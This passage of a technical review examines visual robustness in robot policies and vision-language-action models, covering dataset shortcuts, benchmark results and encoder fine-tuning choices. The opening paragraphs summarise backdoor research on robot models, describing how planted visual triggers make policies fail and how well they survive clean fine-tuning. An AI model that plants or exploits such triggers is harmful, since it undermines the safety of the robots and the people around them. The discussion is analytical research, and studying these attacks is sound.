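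*BadVLA* shows that a frozen vision component can make a policy fail in response to a cue absent from the policy's clean training data, but it doesn't show that training on web photographs makes encoders sensitive to such cues. The attack directly pushes apart the features of images with and without the cue, which is a much stronger pressure than a coincidence in a photograph collection. It also starts from a model already trained on robot data. And the robot fails altogether instead of making the particular mistake a learned association would cause, probably because the rest of the network has never received features like these.

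How well a planted cue survives further training of the whole model depends greatly on how it was planted. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, planted cues in a base robot model and then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations. Their measure was roughly the share of success that the cue destroys. After fine-tuning, this was only 7.8% for ordinary planting through altered demonstrations, 31.7% for the *BadVLA* method, and 95.3% for a method that targets the parts of the model that fine-tuning changes least. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), a cue planted while the policy itself was training kept most of its effect, redirecting the robot in 86.4% of attempts before clean fine-tuning and 73.4% afterwards.

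A bias from web images might last longer than the ordinary cue that Zhou and colleagues planted, because it would sit in the vision backbone. They found that the backbone was among the parts that changed least, with updates 100 to 1,000 times smaller than those of the part that outputs actions. The 7.8% for their ordinary cue may therefore not be the best guide to an accidental bias, even though such a bias has no attacker to place it well.

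An easy first test could use the encoders of Stojnić and colleagues, which already come in matched versions that differ only in how strongly image compression correlated with category during pretraining. Researchers could train the same policy on each frozen version, using images with one compression setting, and then change the setting at test. The scene, robot and task would stay the same. If success rates fell more for policies using the encoders with the stronger correlation, the extra drop would have to come from pretraining.

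## Does pretraining on robot data remove shortcuts or add them?

Robot recordings avoid the mismatch between web photographs and a robot's camera images. They show grippers and tabletops from the robot's viewpoint, and they include the actions a policy has to learn. But no laboratory can record enough alone, so the large collections pool recordings that many laboratories made separately. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, contains over a million episodes. Each laboratory used its own arm, tables and camera angles, and recorded its own tasks, often fewer than ten. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 165 of the collection's 182,158 tasks occur in more than one sub-dataset.

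Vision-language-action models train on such collections and receive a written instruction with each image. The instruction is supposed to determine the task, but if each task comes from only one laboratory, a model can identify the task just as well from the room or the camera angle. Xing and colleagues asked three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one sub-dataset. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task found only in another sub-dataset.

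### Two laboratories and two tasks

Suppose laboratory A has a blue table and records only "put the cup on the shelf", while laboratory B has a white table and records only "open the drawer". A cup and a drawer are in view at both tables. A policy that chooses the task by the table's color and ignores the instruction makes no more errors in training than one that follows the instruction. But when told to open the drawer at the blue table, the first policy puts the cup on the shelf. Another million recordings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the table's color would still predict the task perfectly.

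Xing and colleagues measure this kind of dependence between the task-relevant factors u (here the task) and the irrelevant factors v (the table) with normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2I(u, v) / (H(u) + H(v))

I is the information that u and v share, and H is entropy, both in bits. Ī is 0 if u and v are independent and 1 if each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that have no tasks or backgrounds in common, and in which u and v are independent, they prove that

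Ī = 4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of the entropies of u and v within each sub-dataset. In the example nothing varies within a laboratory, so C = 0 and Ī = 1. If each laboratory instead recorded four tasks in front of four backgrounds in every combination, each of the four entropies would be 2 bits, C would be 8 and Ī would fall to 1/3.

In the second case, the table still indicates which laboratory the image comes from. The policy now needs the instruction to choose among that laboratory's four tasks, but it can rule out the other laboratory's four from the table alone. Variety within each laboratory therefore weakens the shortcut without removing it.

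Overlap between laboratories can remove the correlation between task and background. Xing and colleagues give an upper bound on Ī that falls to zero when the sub-datasets share all their tasks and backgrounds. The bound holds only if the shared tasks and backgrounds are equally common in both laboratories, a condition they don't state. Suppose both laboratories record both tasks at both tables. In laboratory A, 90% of recordings use the cup and, independently, 90% use the blue table. In laboratory B, both figures are 10%. The bound is then 0, but the true value is 0.32. Adding a few drawer recordings at the blue table is therefore not enough to remove the correlation if the recordings remain unbalanced.

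### How fragmented are the real collections?

To measure variety within a sub-dataset, Xing and colleagues took the first image of each episode, computed its DINOv2 and SigLIP features, and compared random pairs x and y:

diversity = 1 / E[ exp(−t‖x − y‖²) ]

Identical images give a diversity of 1. Fragmentation between sub-datasets uses the same formula, with x and y from different sub-datasets. All the robot sub-datasets were far less diverse than photograph collections such as ImageNet and COCO. Even DROID, a recent dataset designed for variety, was less diverse by several orders of magnitude. This gap is less dramatic than it sounds because the formula is exponential. At the paper's setting of t = 20, raising every squared distance from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the diversity by about seven.

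The fragmentation results are more informative. Robot images from different laboratories are broadly similar because most show an indoor tabletop, but hardly any image from one laboratory closely resembles an image from another. The photograph collections overlap with each other much more.

Some sub-datasets are also fragmented internally. In one from Berkeley, people moving around changed the background over the same periods in which the task changed. In one from Carnegie Mellon, each scene has its own tasks. Language Table, by contrast, varies mainly in lighting, which is unrelated to the task and so creates no shortcut.

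### Experiments with planted shortcuts

These measurements show that shortcuts are available but don't show whether policies use them. Xing and colleagues tested this in LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, by training policies on two groups of demonstrations. Each group had its own range of camera angles and its own starting positions for the bowl named in the instruction. They then tested the policies with bowl positions from one group and camera angles from the other.

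The researchers trained two policies from scratch: Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction, and MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model. They also fine-tuned π0, a larger model pretrained on robot data from many sources. When the camera ranges were narrow and far apart, all three relied entirely on the camera angle and never succeeded. Widening the ranges or bringing them closer together raised success above zero. The researchers chose the ranges to find the point where behaviour changes, so the results show the direction of the effect but not its usual size.

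More variety can also make a policy less robust. Increasing the number of camera angles from two to ten reduced MiniVLA's success to zero in the swapped scenes, because each task had its own angle, so the angle identified the task.

On a real arm, π0 learned from 20 left-camera demonstrations to put a tissue bag on a plate, and from 20 right-camera demonstrations to do the same with a snack bag. Both bags were always on the table. The researchers then swapped the cameras. Human judges gave each attempt a shortcut score of 1 if the robot went for the wrong bag, 0.5 if its behaviour was unclear and 0 if it tried to follow the instruction.

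| Training data | Shortcut score | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Each bag filmed by one camera | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third object worked even though the new recordings included no demonstration of either bag with the other camera. Having one task that no longer depended on the viewpoint was enough. With ten attempts per swapped pairing, the improvement from 20% to 75% is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.001), but the difference between the two remedies could be.

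Another experiment also paired each object with its own background. The robot learned to move a banana on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon on a bare table, again with a different camera for each. Digitally swapping the fruits between the training images reduced the shortcut behaviour and also helped in simulation.

Since π0 had already trained on data from many laboratories, these results show that broad pretraining doesn't stop a policy from learning a new shortcut from a few dozen demonstrations. They don't show that pretraining added a shortcut. The results with the spoon and the Coke can come closer to showing that, but Xing and colleagues did not identify which features those policies used.

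### Comparing the scene with and without the object

Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models*, try to correct a policy while it acts, without retraining it. A detector finds the target object in the first image, a second model tracks it, and a third paints it out of every frame. The policy then processes both the original image o and the image ô without the object. The corrected probability of an action a is proportional to

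π(a|o) · [ π(a|o) / π(a|ô) ]^α

The ratio is large for actions that become more likely when the object is visible. Suppose a policy assigns a probability of 0.45 to reaching for the cup and 0.55 to a habitual movement towards the middle of the table. With the cup painted out, the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.90. The corrected probability of reaching for the cup is 0.86 with α = 1 and 0.55 with α = 0.2, the best setting for π0. For policies that output sampled movements instead of probabilities, the method estimates the probabilities from 24 samples.

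Across nine simulated tasks in unmodified scenes, the correction raised average success from 16.8% to 25.3% for OpenVLA, from 13.8% to 17.9% for the smaller model Octo, and from 63.9% to 69.6% for π0. The gain depends on removing the object properly. On a can-picking task, OpenVLA's success rose from 25% to 40% with the full mask, but only to 27% when the mask missed 60% of the object's pixels. The correction roughly doubles the computing time per step because it requires processing two images.

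Wu and colleagues also tested ten changed scenes, including ones with different brightness, new table textures, added objects and new spatial arrangements. Changing the brightness lowered success by 48% for OpenVLA in simulation and by 75% for π0 on a real robot, where π0 had trained on only ten demonstrations per task. The correction reduced the losses in all ten scenes, but the paper shows the recovery under changed brightness only in a plot.

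In four of the ten scenes, the corrected policy did better than the uncorrected policy had done in the original scene. But the correction also raises success when nothing has changed, so this doesn't show that it removed the whole effect of the change. It also can't restore information that the policy fails to detect. If dim light hides the cup from the encoder, painting out the cup changes little and the ratio stays near 1. The arm remains visible in both images, so the method may also discount legitimate information about where the arm is.

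### Current models under new lighting and backgrounds

LIBERO's standard test repeats the training tasks with barely visible differences in the objects' positions (*LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Many models now succeed in over 95% of attempts. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 10,030 altered versions of the tasks, with seven kinds of change. Under the official protocol, described in *DIVA* (2026), a policy trains only on the standard demonstrations, which include none of these changes.

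*IndustrialVLA-Bench* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models on the same test, and *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) reports results for a model of that name. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | Source | Standard | Light | Background | Object layout | Camera | Robot's start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Fei and colleagues | 77 | 8 | 35 | 29 | 1 | 4 |
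| π0 | Fei and colleagues | 94 | 85 | 81 | 69 | 14 | 6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Fei and colleagues | 97 | 89 | 93 | 74 | 56 | 32 |
| π0.5 | Wang and colleagues | 97 | 97 | 96 | 86 | 71 | 75 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | Wang and colleagues | 98 | 95 | 94 | 75 | 64 | 38 |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Wang and colleagues | 98 | 95 | 90 | 76 | 40 | 56 |
| MachEmbodied-U0 | *MachEmbodied-U0* | 99 | 98 | 82 | 85 | 70 | 76 |

In this simulator, the newer models lose almost nothing under new lighting, and all but MachEmbodied-U0 lose less than ten points with new backgrounds. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with 95% under new lighting, 94% with new backgrounds and 66% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a higher total than any of these, 87.8%, but that total is inconsistent with its results for each kind of change. With the standard number of versions of each kind, the total would be only 83.4% even with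 a perfect score for image noise.

Part of the robustness to lighting comes from a second camera. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main camera and left only the one on the robot's wrist, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera scored 77% under new lighting, compared with 89% for the full version. The two versions scored the same with new backgrounds, so the wrist camera doesn't explain that result.

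Results outside LIBERO-Plus are more mixed. In *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), GR00T N1.5 succeeded in 59 of 80 simulated household episodes under normal lighting and in 57 under the strongest lighting change. The outcome changed in 18 episodes, with ten going from success to failure and eight from failure to success. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary randomness in the policy.

*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found larger losses. Under changed brightness, π0.5 kept only 77% of its original success, far less than in LIBERO-Plus. One likely reason is that LIBERO-MOR alters the camera image itself, whereas LIBERO-Plus changes the simulated lamps. Even with added objects, the mildest of LIBERO-MOR's 22 disturbances, the seven models kept only 78% of their success on average. One model, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% under both mild and strong motion blur, so part of the loss may come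 from the test set-up rather than the disturbances.

### Moved objects, moved cameras and new instructions

The largest losses in the table come from changes that a policy can't handle by ignoring part of the image. Starting the robot in a different pose changes which movements are right, so it isn't a distractor. Moving the camera is a visual shift, because the scene and the right action stay the same, but it changes where every object appears in the image, so the policy has to work out a new relation between image positions and movements.

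"Object layout" in LIBERO-Plus covers both added objects, which are distractors, and moved targets, which change the task. Fei and colleagues separated the two and found that added objects reduced the performance of π0 and four other models only a little, while a moved target reduced it a lot. In LIBERO-PRO, both OpenVLA and π0 failed completely once the target had moved by more than 0.2 simulator units, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4. When Zhou and colleagues removed the target, the robot still reached for the target's usual location.

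Rewording an instruction usually reduces success less than moving an object does, but this can be because the policy ignores the instruction. On one group of LIBERO tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with the real one. When Fei and colleagues asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. The scene alone is enough to identify the task, so this is the two-laboratory problem within a single dataset.

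However, OpenVLA-OFT doesn't ignore language completely. In tests by Chen and colleagues, it kept about 65% of its success under the other language changes but only 0.4% when the instruction contained competing content. Several other models kept over 60% with competing content. The drop may simply come from the instruction format OpenVLA-OFT is set up for.

### More scenes or better combinations?

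Broader data helps when it varies the scene separately from the task. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations from altered versions of the LIBERO tasks. The model's overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score with moved cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. Its scores with changed lighting and backgrounds rose by only two to three points because they were already high. The new training data included the same kinds of change as the tests, so these gains are weak evidence that the model would handle other kinds.

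π0.5's improvement over π0 also fits this explanation. Xing and colleagues note that its developers largely avoided Open X-Embodiment and used data in which they deliberately held some factors fixed and varied others. But π0.5 also has a different design, so its better scores can't be credited to the data alone.

The evidence therefore doesn't show that more robot data always removes shortcuts. If ten new rooms are each recorded with a different task, the policy can learn ten new shortcuts by using the room to predict the task. Recording the same tasks in every room prevents this, because the room no longer helps predict the task. An engineer with a limited budget would probably gain more from recording a few existing tasks in a second room than from recording new tasks there.

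### Is the encoder responsible?

Most of these scores measure whole policies, in which the image encoder, language model and action layers were trained together or combined in different ways. A robot that ignores its instruction may still have an excellent image encoder. OpenVLA and the version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera build on the same pretrained model and use only the main camera, but with new backgrounds OpenVLA scored 35% and OpenVLA-OFT scored 94%. Differences outside the encoder could explain much of that gap, but fine-tuning may also have changed the two encoders differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the later layers.

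*Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes differences in robustness to how the policy receives the vision-language model's features, not to the model. The paper's own policy lost 1.6 points under new lighting and 1.1 with new backgrounds, but 79 when the camera moved.

The DINOv2 and SigLIP features that Xing and colleagues used form separate clusters for different laboratories, so encoders trained on web images preserve the cues that identify a laboratory.

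*What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) trained one policy to align with features from DINOv3, SigLIP or VGGT (a network for 3D geometry). Success under new lighting was between 94.6% and 96.2%, compared with 96.0% without alignment, and success with new backgrounds changed just as little. When the cameras were moved, success rose from 48.2% without alignment to between 55.4% and 58.0% with it. The choice of features barely affected robustness to distractors here, perhaps because the policy already handled them well.

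Training an encoder on robot data gave no obvious advantage in Yeom and colleagues' action test. With frozen encoders, LAPA, which was trained on Open X-Embodiment, had an R² of 0.41, about the same as V-JEPA 2, which was trained on internet video. After fine-tuning, LAPA reached 0.51, far below V-JEPA 2. The two encoders also differ in their training objectives. The test used clean images, so these scores don't measure robustness to distractors.

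The sticker experiment described earlier could be adapted to robot data. Researchers would train one policy on data where each task is confined to its own room and another on data where every task appears in every room. They would then freeze both encoders, train a new policy head on each with balanced data, and compare the results. None of these studies made that comparison.

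## Should the encoder be frozen, fine-tuned or used only as a teacher?

Freezing an encoder preserves the invariance it learned in pretraining, but also its weaknesses, such as imprecise information about where objects are. Fine-tuning can add the missing detail, but it can also make the features specific to the one table in the demonstrations, because the task loss constrains the encoder only on the training images.

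A small example shows how. Suppose a pretrained encoder outputs the object's position p and ignores the table's brightness b. During fine-tuning the policy computes

a = p + v·b + d

where v is an encoder weight and d is a constant in the policy head, both starting at 0. The right action is p + 0.6, p averages zero, and the table is always light (b = 1). The error is then v + d − 0.6 on every image, so v and d receive the same gradient. With equal learning rates both end at 0.3 and the training error is zero, but on a dark table (b = 0) every action is off by 0.3. With a frozen encoder, v stays at 0, d rises to 0.6, and the dark table changes nothing. If the encoder learns at one tenth of the head's rate, v ends at 0.6/11, or about 0.05.

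Freezing the encoder only prevents training from adding a dependence on brightness to its features. If the features already encode brightness, the policy head can still learn to use it.

### Evidence for freezing

Yuan and colleagues compared frozen and fine-tuned versions of PIE-G, their model-free agent with an ImageNet encoder. Under moving video backgrounds, the frozen version scored 600 on Walker Walk and the fine-tuned one 455. The scores were 852 and 771 on Walker Stand, and 150 and 122 on Cheetah Run, where the gap is not much larger than the spread between runs. The fine-tuned agents still beat SVEA, the best of the agents trained from scratch, on Walker Walk and Cheetah Run, so PIE-G kept some of its advantage after fine-tuning. We can't tell from these returns whether fine-tuning damaged the encoder's invariance or just made the task harder to learn, because either would lower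 the score.

Jones and colleagues give clearer evidence, since they also report returns in the training scenes. They compared frozen, partly fine-tuned and fully fine-tuned versions of DINOv2 and CLIP. Partial fine-tuning updated only the last three of the twelve transformer layers. In earlier work on transformers, tuning the last quarter of the layers had reached 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. The encoder's learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁶, one tenth of the rate for the rest of the agent.

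On the table task, more fine-tuning gave higher returns in the training scene, but only the frozen and partly fine-tuned agents coped with the dark table. In the driving task, the fully fine-tuned agents still did fairly well under the weaker weather changes and collapsed only under the stronger ones, so a mild test can miss the damage from fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning apparently used the low learning rate too, so a low rate alone did not protect the encoder. In the example above, the brightness of the table is useless for the task. But if the texture of a real table helps the agent, for instance to locate the gripper, training keeps strengthening the agent's dependence on that texture even at a low rate.

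In clear-weather driving, frozen CLIP had a much lower return than every other version, while partly fine-tuned CLIP was among the best. Jones and colleagues attribute the frozen version's low return to CLIP's lack of detailed spatial information. Fine-tuning did not measurably speed up learning in either task, though with three runs per version only a large difference would have been detectable.

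### Measuring what an encoder has forgotten

Jones and colleagues measured forgetting by testing whether the encoders could still classify photographs after training on the control task. They took 20,000 ImageNet images, used 80% as labelled references, and gave each remaining image the most common label among the five references nearest to it in feature space. This classifier has no weights to train, so it can't compensate for damaged features.

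Partial fine-tuning lowered ImageNet accuracy but usually gave better results than freezing under the hardest shifts, except with DINOv2 in the strongest weather changes. Jones and colleagues suggest that this is because DINOv2 lost relatively more accuracy than CLIP when partly fine-tuned. A fall in ImageNet accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't measure lost robustness, because controlling a robot arm doesn't require telling dog breeds apart.

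Attention maps show that, in the training scene, every version of the CLIP agent attended to the object the arm had to pick up. On the dark table, the frozen and partly fine-tuned versions attended strongly to the new object, a fork, while the fully fine-tuned version's attention was more diffuse and fell more on the table. Jones and colleagues suspect that this version had learned to use the texture of the light table. The maps fit that explanation, but they come from only a few example images.

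### Evidence for fine-tuning

Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned three encoders on demonstrations of tasks with a simulated dexterous hand. The table gives average success rates.

| Encoder | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned on randomly shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVR | 52.9% | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| R3M | 64.0% | 55.5% | 80.5% |
| MVP | 44.0% | 18.7% | 31.1% |
| Trained from scratch | – | 19.4% | 63.1% |

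Fine-tuning on the plain images made all three encoders worse, presumably because a large network can overfit 100 demonstrations. Fine-tuning with random shifts improved PVR and R3M over their frozen versions by 12 and 16 points. The frozen policies trained without shifts, so the table doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of augmentation.

Fine-tuned MVP did worse than frozen MVP. Hansen and colleagues attribute this to transformers being hard to optimise. That can't be the whole explanation, since other studies have fine-tuned DINOv2 transformers with good results.

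In their discussion, Hansen and colleagues also say that fine-tuned encoders are more robust to visual variation than frozen ones. The success rates in the table were measured in unchanged scenes, so they don't support that claim.

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, where freezing DINOv2 cut average success on the 40 LIBERO tasks from 97.0% to 77.2%. The policy reads the patch features through 48 learned queries per camera, so a poor summary vector can't explain the drop. The frozen features themselves seem to lack detail, as the probe described earlier also suggests. Each version was trained only once, but a 20-point gap over 2,000 test episodes is probably too large to be due to chance variation between training runs.

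Even after fine-tuning, a pretrained encoder can do worse than one trained from scratch. In the same policy, a fine-tuned ImageNet ResNet-34 reached 74.5%, compared with 82.1% for the same network trained from random weights.

This result is consistent with the evidence for freezing. According to the paper, LIBERO's test scenes follow the same distribution as the demonstrations, so the 20 points measure skill in a familiar scene. In a single experiment by Jones and colleagues, full fine-tuning raised the returns of their pretrained encoders on the light table but sharply reduced them on the dark one. Running the frozen and fine-tuned compact policies on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the same tasks, would show whether their ranking also reverses.

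### Small adapters and augmented images

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how an encoder can change. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds a trainable correction:

W = W₀ + BA

B and A are thin matrices that share a small inner dimension r. For a 1,024 by 1,024 weight matrix and r = 16, the correction has 32,768 trainable weights instead of about a million. The features can then change in fewer ways, but the changes can still be large.

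In *La-JEPA*, Clémente, Xue and colleagues (2026) put such adapters into V-JEPA 2.1, a video encoder, and trained a small policy on its features, then removed one component at a time. They trained these policies only on clean scenes from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. The benchmark's randomised scenes add clutter and new textures.

| Component removed | RoboTwin, clean | RoboTwin, randomised | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus |
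|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 33.1% | 97.9% | 79.5% |
| Adapters | 81.7% | 32.1% | 97.1% | 74.8% |
| Image augmentation | 83.2% | 18.0% | 95.6% | 66.5% |

The adapters added four to five points on LIBERO-Plus and in RoboTwin's clean scenes. In RoboTwin's randomised scenes, their effect was smaller than the variation between training runs. Augmentation mattered far more in the altered scenes, where removing it lowered scores by 13 to 15 points. Some of that gain is unsurprising, because the augmentations include changes in brightness and colour, and LIBERO-Plus tests new lighting. The new textures and clutter in RoboTwin resemble the augmentations less.

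The adapters also seem to help only when combined with the augmentation. When Clémente and colleagues removed both, and also stopped randomly hiding cameras and joint readings during training, success on LIBERO-Plus was 67.3%, about the same as when they removed only the augmentation. In separate runs, adapters without augmentation left success with moved cameras unchanged at 44%, while augmentation without adapters raised it to 75%. Those runs also differed in length, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Hansen and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning helped only with shifted images.

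These experiments show that adapters can improve task performance without an obvious loss of robustness. None of them includes a fully fine-tuned V-JEPA encoder, so they don't show whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning would.

Clémente and colleagues also found a fault in LIBERO-Plus. For 8,493 of its 10,030 variants, the released evaluator adds the settings of the visual change to the robot's instruction, such as "light 1" after a sentence about a bowl. The ablation above uses these faulty instructions. Correcting them raised the scores of the La-JEPA policies by four to six points and the score of Fast-WAM, a policy built on a video generator, by 19. Scores for the re-tested policies built on vision-language models changed by at most 1.4 points, so the fault probably matters little for most of the earlier LIBERO-Plus results.

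### Slower learning and feature penalties

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Latent RL Priors for Data-Efficient Dexterous Manipulation*, varied the encoder's learning rate and held the rest of the training recipe constant. Their simulated robot hand had to grasp a brush and turn it to a target pose, using DINOv2 features and a frozen action network. Small encoder updates improved success when the pose had to be within 1.5 cm of the target, but larger updates reduced it. The harm was greatest with 500 demonstrations, where results also varied more between runs. Tuning the encoder helped less consistently when the tolerance was 5 cm, which suggests that it mainly improved precision. They did not change the appearance of the scene, so the experiment did not directly test robustness to visual distractors.

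Another option is to train the whole encoder and penalise departures from the original features:

L = L_task + λ‖f(o) − f₀(o)‖²

Here f₀ is a frozen copy of the pretrained encoder. In the table-brightness example, any positive λ brings v back to 0, because the constant d can supply the whole 0.6 without adding to the penalty. When a texture lowers the task error, however, the penalty only limits how far the features move towards it. The penalty also covers only the training images, so an encoder can match f₀ closely on light wood and still drift from it on dark wood, unless the training set includes altered images or photographs of other scenes.

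A related method, aligning a policy with the features of a separate pretrained encoder, has shown modest results. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, it helped mainly when the cameras moved.

### Pretrained features as a training target

An encoder can also influence a policy without supplying any of its input. *Ego Guidance* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model to output actions and, in a separate branch, to predict the features of a camera image about half a second later. In its simplest form the extra loss is

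‖g(H) − φ(o_future)‖²

where H is the model's internal state, g the prediction branch and φ a frozen pretrained encoder. The branch and φ are absent from the finished robot policy, so they add no computing time. They can affect the actions only by changing H during training. This also lets the model learn from videos of people, which contain no robot actions.

The researchers compared six choices of the target encoder φ on the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. Average success was 76.2% with SigLIP 2, 75.6% with the image encoder of Qwen3.5 and 74.9% with DINOv2, but 60.0% with the Wan2.2 autoencoder, which learned to reproduce pixels. DINOv2 gave the best results under sensor noise and changed object layouts, while the Qwen encoder did best under new lighting and backgrounds.

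The order of the top three is uncertain. In another experiment, what appears to be the same SigLIP 2 design scored 74.3%, so a difference of one or two points may mean nothing. The 15-point gap to the pixel autoencoder is more convincing. As in pretraining, a target built to reproduce pixels puts more pressure on the model to represent details such as the table's grain. The autoencoder also used a different noise schedule and loss weighting, which may account for some of the gap.

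The comparison doesn't include a model trained without a prediction target, so it doesn't show how much prediction helps overall. La-JEPA, which also predicts future features during training, provides partial evidence. Removing this prediction lowered its success by 4.5 points on LIBERO-Plus and 2.9 points in the randomised RoboTwin scenes.

On a real two-armed robot, *Ego Guidance* compared its policy with π0.5, a model trained on much more robot data. The researchers dimmed the lights and added a flashing coloured lamp, covered the table with a checked cloth, or put a similar object beside the target. Each test had ten attempts.

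| Task and policy | Original scene | Lighting | Tablecloth | Similar object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a cucumber, *Ego Guidance* | 9 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Move a cucumber, π0.5 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Hand over a flower, *Ego Guidance* | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Hand over a flower, π0.5 | 9 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Across the changed scenes, *Ego Guidance* succeeded in 26 of 60 attempts and the larger π0.5 in 28, so predicting features brought no general advantage over the larger model. Either policy can fail quickly when the movement itself needs precision, as in the flower task.

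### Distilling several vision models into a small one

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *All-For-One*, start with a large teacher policy. It receives the camera image, an outline of the task's objects and an estimated depth map, the last two from large pretrained vision models. Three small encoders turn these inputs into feature vectors, and the teacher learns from demonstrations by behaviour cloning. A small student then receives only the camera image and learns with the loss

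L = L_BC + λ Σₘ (1 − cos(zₘ, z))

where L_BC is the behaviour-cloning loss, z is the student's feature vector and the zₘ are the teacher's three. The student has to copy the demonstrated actions and also represent where the objects are and how far away. Lee and colleagues lower λ from 1 to 0 during training, though a constant value worked about as well.

Over seven simulated tasks, the student succeeded in 92.6% of attempts, compared with 84.6% for the same network trained without a teacher. Policies that kept a large encoder reached 87.1% with DINOv2 and 89.1% with R3M. The student also beat its teacher, with one fiftieth of the delay. Lee and colleagues attribute this partly to errors in the outlines and depth maps, which disturb the teacher while it acts but don't affect the student after training.

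They also changed the lighting and the desk mat and added clutter, and report that the method is robust to these shifts. An object's outline contains no table texture, so training the student to match the teacher's features encourages it to separate the object from its surroundings. This could help with the moving tray described earlier, which predicts the right action but lies outside the outline. As with the feature penalty, however, the student is trained to match its teacher only on the training images. If every demonstration has the same mat, the student can still rely on the mat to find the object.

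### Choosing for a particular robot

For a robot that will stay in one scene with steady lighting, fine-tuning is better. The compact policy gained 20 points from it, and relying on the table does no harm if the table never changes. The training images should still include small random shifts, and with only a few hundred demonstrations the encoder should have a low learning rate. A distilled student is worth considering if the robot's computer is too slow for a large encoder.

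If the scene will vary in ways the engineer can record, the demonstrations should include that variation, which makes full fine-tuning much less risky. The fully fine-tuned compact policy trained on 2,500 clean and 25,000 randomised RoboTwin demonstrations and succeeded in 75.8% of attempts in clean scenes and 73.4% in randomised ones. La-JEPA's smallest policy, when trained on clean scenes alone, succeeded in 85.5% of attempts in clean scenes and 33.9% in randomised ones. Training on the full set raised those rates to 89.2% and 89.4%. The full set is about ten times larger, but size alone probably would not remove the gap between clean and randomised scenes.

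When nobody can record the visual changes in advance, a frozen or partly fine-tuned encoder with strong image augmentation is the safer starting point. Partial fine-tuning did better with DINOv2 on the dark table, while freezing did better in bad weather. Scores from the training scene are a poor way to choose because they tend to favour the most heavily fine-tuned version. A better test is to compare the fine-tuned version with a frozen one after changing something the demonstrations held constant, such as the tablecloth or the lamp. Twenty attempts with each are too few to separate two good policies, but they should reveal a collapse like the one on the dark table.
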